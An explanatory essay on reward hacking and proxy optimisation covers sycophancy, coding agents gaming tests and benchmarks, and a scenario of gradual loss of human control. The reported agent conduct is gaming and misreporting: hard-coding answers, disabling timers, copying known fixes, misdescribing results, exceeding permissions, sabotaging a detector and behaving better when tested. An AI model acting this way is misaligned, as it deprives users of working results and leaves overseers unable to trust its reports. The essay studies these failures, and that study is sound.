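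In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth builds on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell to analyse proxies that leave out something of value. Suppose the world contains happiness, x, and beauty, y, and its true value is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy pushes beauty to zero and happiness to 4.25. The world's value then falls from 6 to 4.25 if it began with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each.

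Neth proves that maximising such a proxy eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start if two conditions hold: something the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every feasible world with that thing at its minimum would be worse than the starting one. The earlier example of the doctor whose bonus led her to drop follow-up appointments altogether meets these conditions. The proof also assumes that resources are limited and that the search reaches the proxy's maximum. It does not establish how soon the decline begins.

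Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a conclusion closer to Yudkowsky's. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the course of action that scores best on a fixed objective about outcomes. They assume that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal turns out far worse than acting at random, since an incompetent agent can do little damage. Under these conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers give it an impractically large amount of information about what they value. In the same model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

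These theorems describe agents that come close to maximising their objective, but training only partly maximises it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) still treats severe failure as the plausible default, because nobody can show in advance that a particular objective is safe or find the point at which it breaks down. This justifies caution, but failing to rule out a disaster does not show that it is likely. Gao and colleagues found a gradual decline that they could predict from smaller experiments, but only because they had a gold score, which developers working with real human values do not have.

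### KL penalties and quantilizers

The standard remedy is the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to the kind of answers that its reward model judges most reliably. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure across methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to get similar gains, and a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially.

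The penalty can fail completely if the proxy is heavy-tailed. Suppose a model gives its ordinary answers almost all the time, but with a small probability c/t it gives an answer that scores above a very large number t. This adds about c to its average score. Extreme scores were not especially rare under the original model, so the KL divergence, and with it the penalty, shrinks towards zero as t grows. The model's true value hardly improves.

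Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on a proposal to use a different measure, the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of how much likelier an action becomes. Let r now stand for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting model, and let g be the gain in the proxy. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, then

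true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.2 when the χ² divergence is 2. When the divergence is 5, the lower bound is −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen. Developers must know the correlation to use this guarantee, and it applies only if the trained model does only things the starting model could have done.

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the search. Her quantilizer starts with ordinary options, such as the answers a model would give before RLHF, ranks them by proxy score, and chooses at random from the top fraction q. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times its ordinary level. If one ordinary answer in a million causes a disaster, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 per cent causes one at most once in 10,000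 answers. This holds however wrong the proxy is. Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before.

The cap is useful only if ordinary behaviour is already very safe, and it weakens when a system makes many choices. Ten successive choices, each from the better half of the options, could raise the cap to 1,024 times the ordinary level of expected harm. A quantilizer also can't guarantee a benefit. With independent heavy-tailed errors, the options at the very top of the ranking are there because of their errors, so their true value is close to average. Choosing a larger q reduces this problem but gives up good options when the proxy is accurate.

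Neth favours a simpler policy of optimising until things start to get worse and then stopping. This works only if someone notices the decline, but in 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a model before understanding what was wrong with it.

### Flattery and goblins

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

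OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both produced good results before the release. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results. The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training, whereas the testers' impressions were closer to a held-out measure. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems of this kind even when the figures looked good.

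OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. When staff compared answers to the same problems, they found that the reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked.

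The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples made this worse, since some of those answers already mentioned goblins. Staff found that the model also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often. No test score had dropped, and a single mention of a goblin did no harm, so the pattern became obvious only over several generations of models.

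OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins.

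## AI agents that game their tests

A badly chosen score can lead an AI system to skip its task altogether. OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. A post by Victoria Krakovna's team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, explains that the points for targets had made circling the best strategy (2020). Krakovna also keeps a public list of such cases.

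The boat's controller had no idea what a race was. Language models can explain what their users want, yet they sometimes do something similar.

### Tests as targets

Programmers check their work with automated tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands until it finishes a job. To train one, developers give it programming tasks, run tests on its work and reward the attempts that pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for the goal of working code. Unlike a reward model, a test doesn't predict anyone's opinion, but it checks only the cases its writer thought of.

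Suppose the task is to sort lists of numbers, and the tests use three lists. An agent can write a real sorting program, or one that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers. It may also be able to edit the tests, tamper with the program that calculates the score, or find a finished solution on the computer. These shortcuts are all forms of reward hacking.

Training seems to encourage agents to game their tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with possible shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering a scoring function. Reinforcement learning was associated with a rise in the rate of these exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

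### Telling a model not to cheat

Much of the early evidence comes from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. In one of its tasks, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program searched the scoring software for the answer that software had already calculated, returned that answer and disabled the timer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, and on one task it cheated in every run. METR thought the main reason might be that RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. Staff found these cases by reviewing suspicious runs by hand, and they probably missed some.

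METR then added different instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Addition to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
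| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, differences of this size could easily be chance. The instructions may have helped a little, but they did not solve the problem. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" all ten times, so it had not misunderstood what people wanted. METR also paid people for good scores on its tasks and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier options, such as starting the clock late.

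METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. On hard tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to seem to have finished, though METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. Many of the incidents came from companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what agents will do than of how often they do it. METR did measure a rate on early tasks from MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate a program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts, according to Rogero. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on a test.

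### Visible and hidden tests

Chicago's second school test has a close equivalent in software. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 30 programs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

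Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden scores varied widely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. One agent had to write a compiler, which translates code into instructions that a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

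Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but an honest programmer of limited skill might produce the same result, because the hidden tests are harder. Their measure therefore mixes gaming with ordinary failure. Adding visible tests of combined features did not reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden pass rates. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

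*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added little once a second language model had judged whether an agent cheated. The study used programming puzzles in which agents could easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files, and such cheating is usually obvious from the code. A language model judge can detect this cheating, but hidden tests are still useful for checking whether a large program works.

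### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of coding ability from 2024. It has 500 real problems from public software projects, and a fix counts if it passes tests that the agent can't see. OpenAI, which had released this version, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because some problems were flawed and some had appeared in models' training data, not because of cheating during the test. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems they reviewed, all of which o3 had often failed. Most of these flaws were tests that rejected correct fixes. All the leading models OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from their training data.

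Agents did cheat on the benchmark, though. *Maco-RL* (2026), which introduces a training method, reports that a model searched a project's version history, the record of every change, and copied the official fix. The tests could also be too lenient. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) sampled 49 tasks and got an incorrect fix past the tests in 14 of them. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, scores were 14 percentage points higher on those 14 tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. This suggests that weak tests inflated the scores, but all 14 tasks came from two software projects, which may have been easier for models in ways the ratings didn't reflect.

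OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but agents could copy answers on it too. Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an AI auditor to read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor classified 63 per cent of the successful runs as ones in which the model had looked up the known fix, mostly on the web. When Jain removed the version history and blocked most internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

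Copying also exaggerated progress. On a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Opus 4.8 Max beat the older Opus 4.6 Max by 15 points under ordinary conditions but by only 6 under strict ones. Some of that narrowing may come from losing access to legitimate information online. The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Jain found that strict conditions lowered Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reported that removing the later version history alone lowered it by nearly seven.

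Test designers have responded by closing these routes. The research group Epoch AI calls the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It still runs the benchmark, but deletes the later history and blocks network access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised benchmark meant to be harder to game, came out in October 2026.

### Whether abler systems game more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of varying ability on flawed proxies in simulated environments. In one, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The goal was short journeys, and the proxy was average speed. Less capable agents let the cars merge, but more capable ones learned to block the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving quickly while the cars behind the blockage stood still. In several environments, a small increase in ability led to a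 sudden change of strategy and a sharp fall in the true score, with no warning sign in the proxy score.

Recent studies disagree about whether more capable language models cheat more. Jain found that newer Claude models copied much more than older ones, but found no such trend among OpenAI's GPT models. Rogero cites another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, on which more capable models generally cheated more, except for Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps on SpecBench for more capable models. The results differ partly because of what the researchers measured. The SpecBench gap includes failures of skill, which should become less common as models improve. Results also depend on how hard the tasks are. In Thaman's tests, some models that did not cheat on standard tasks cheated on harder versions. A more capable model has less need to cheat on any particular task, but it can find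 more ways to cheat when it gets stuck.

### Effects on other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew it could exploit. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people and undermine safety research, although the training had rewarded neither. When they asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. RLHF made the model behave well in ordinary chats but not in more complex tasks.

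"Inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, helped much more. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This may be because the model does not learn to associate cheating with defying its instructions, but researchers do not fully understand the effect. Rogero notes that later work found gaps in the protection, and the method does nothing to make the code work. The researchers also chose exploitable tasks and taught the model how to exploit them, so the experiment demonstrates a danger but does not show how common it is in normal training.

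### Low cheating rates as a target

By late 2026 some leading models rarely cheated on tests designed to catch them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. In December 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, against 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These figures don't establish that cheating has fallen since METR tested o3, because METR used different tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides better evidence of a fall, because it compares several models on one benchmark. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next lowest.

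In one environment where Fable 5.2 still cheated, peralice then added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 had also described some of its solutions falsely, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code, which peralice at first mistook for grader errors. The experiment covered a single environment and took only a couple of days. The added line may also have made clear that honest conduct was part of the task, in which case the model was following an instruction and not just behaving better because it was being tested.

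A July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, offers some support for the more worrying interpretation. The researchers trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading system would reward, then gave it tasks where the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. A model with that tendency might stop cheating only where it expected a grader to penalise cheating.

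Companies publish cheating rates and want them to fall, so low rates are already a target. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes its figures closer to a held-out measure. Privacy is less useful if a model can recognise a test it has never seen. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's analysis found signs of test awareness shaping a decision in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

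METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It suggested fixing the flaw in the scoring instead. Records of ordinary use are a better check than another test, because users are not trying to measure cheating. Transluce, a research group, examined real coding sessions and found that nearly 2 per cent involved severe cases of agents exaggerating their success or evading review, according to Rogero. The study came out in August 2026, before the newest models, so the low rates from November still need checking against records of ordinary use.

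### Ambiguous instructions

Some apparent cheating may be a fair reading of a vague request. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program. The instructions described the game as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" but did not forbid outside help. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as what the model could work out for itself, and Astra played five more runs without the engine and lost them all.

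Five runs are too few to show that the behaviour had stopped, because a model that cheated 40 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of completing five runs without cheating. Hoang's follow-up tests are more convincing. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" reduced engine use to one run in ten, and three other short definitions reduced it to none in ten. Hoang had picked these wordings from 41 candidates but tested them again on new games.

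This weakens the case that Astra knowingly broke a rule. But Astra never mentioned the engine in its final reports, and a player who thought the engine was legitimate would have had no reason to leave it out. Ambiguity also cannot explain METR's results, where o3 planned to cheat in most runs even after an explicit instruction not to. One commenter on Hoang's post objected that people who use an AI system need to know in advance that it will do what they mean, and cannot try dozens of wordings to find one that works.

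### A society steered by measurable proxies

Paul Christiano, whose robot-hand experiment had shown how human feedback can go wrong, described how this problem might affect a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher profits, than goals they can't, such as actual safety or products that improve people's lives. In his scenario, people at first notice the difference and improve the measures. As AI systems take over more decisions, people find it harder to understand or correct what is happening, while the figures continue to look good. They gradually lose control over the future, with no single moment of collapse.

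Coding agents fit the early part of this story. Researchers keep finding and closing exploits, which is possible because they can run a program and see whether it works. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, concludes that no fixed reward remains effective as models become more capable, so checking methods must improve with them. Christiano's argument depends on whether those methods can keep up, which is more doubtful in fields such as policing or education, where nobody has a hidden test of the real goal.

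In October 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued for giving AI narrower tasks and simpler metrics. The SpecBench results support narrower tasks, since the worst gaps were far smaller for short programs than for long ones. The results are less clear on simpler metrics, because richer tests made the database much better but the compiler worse.
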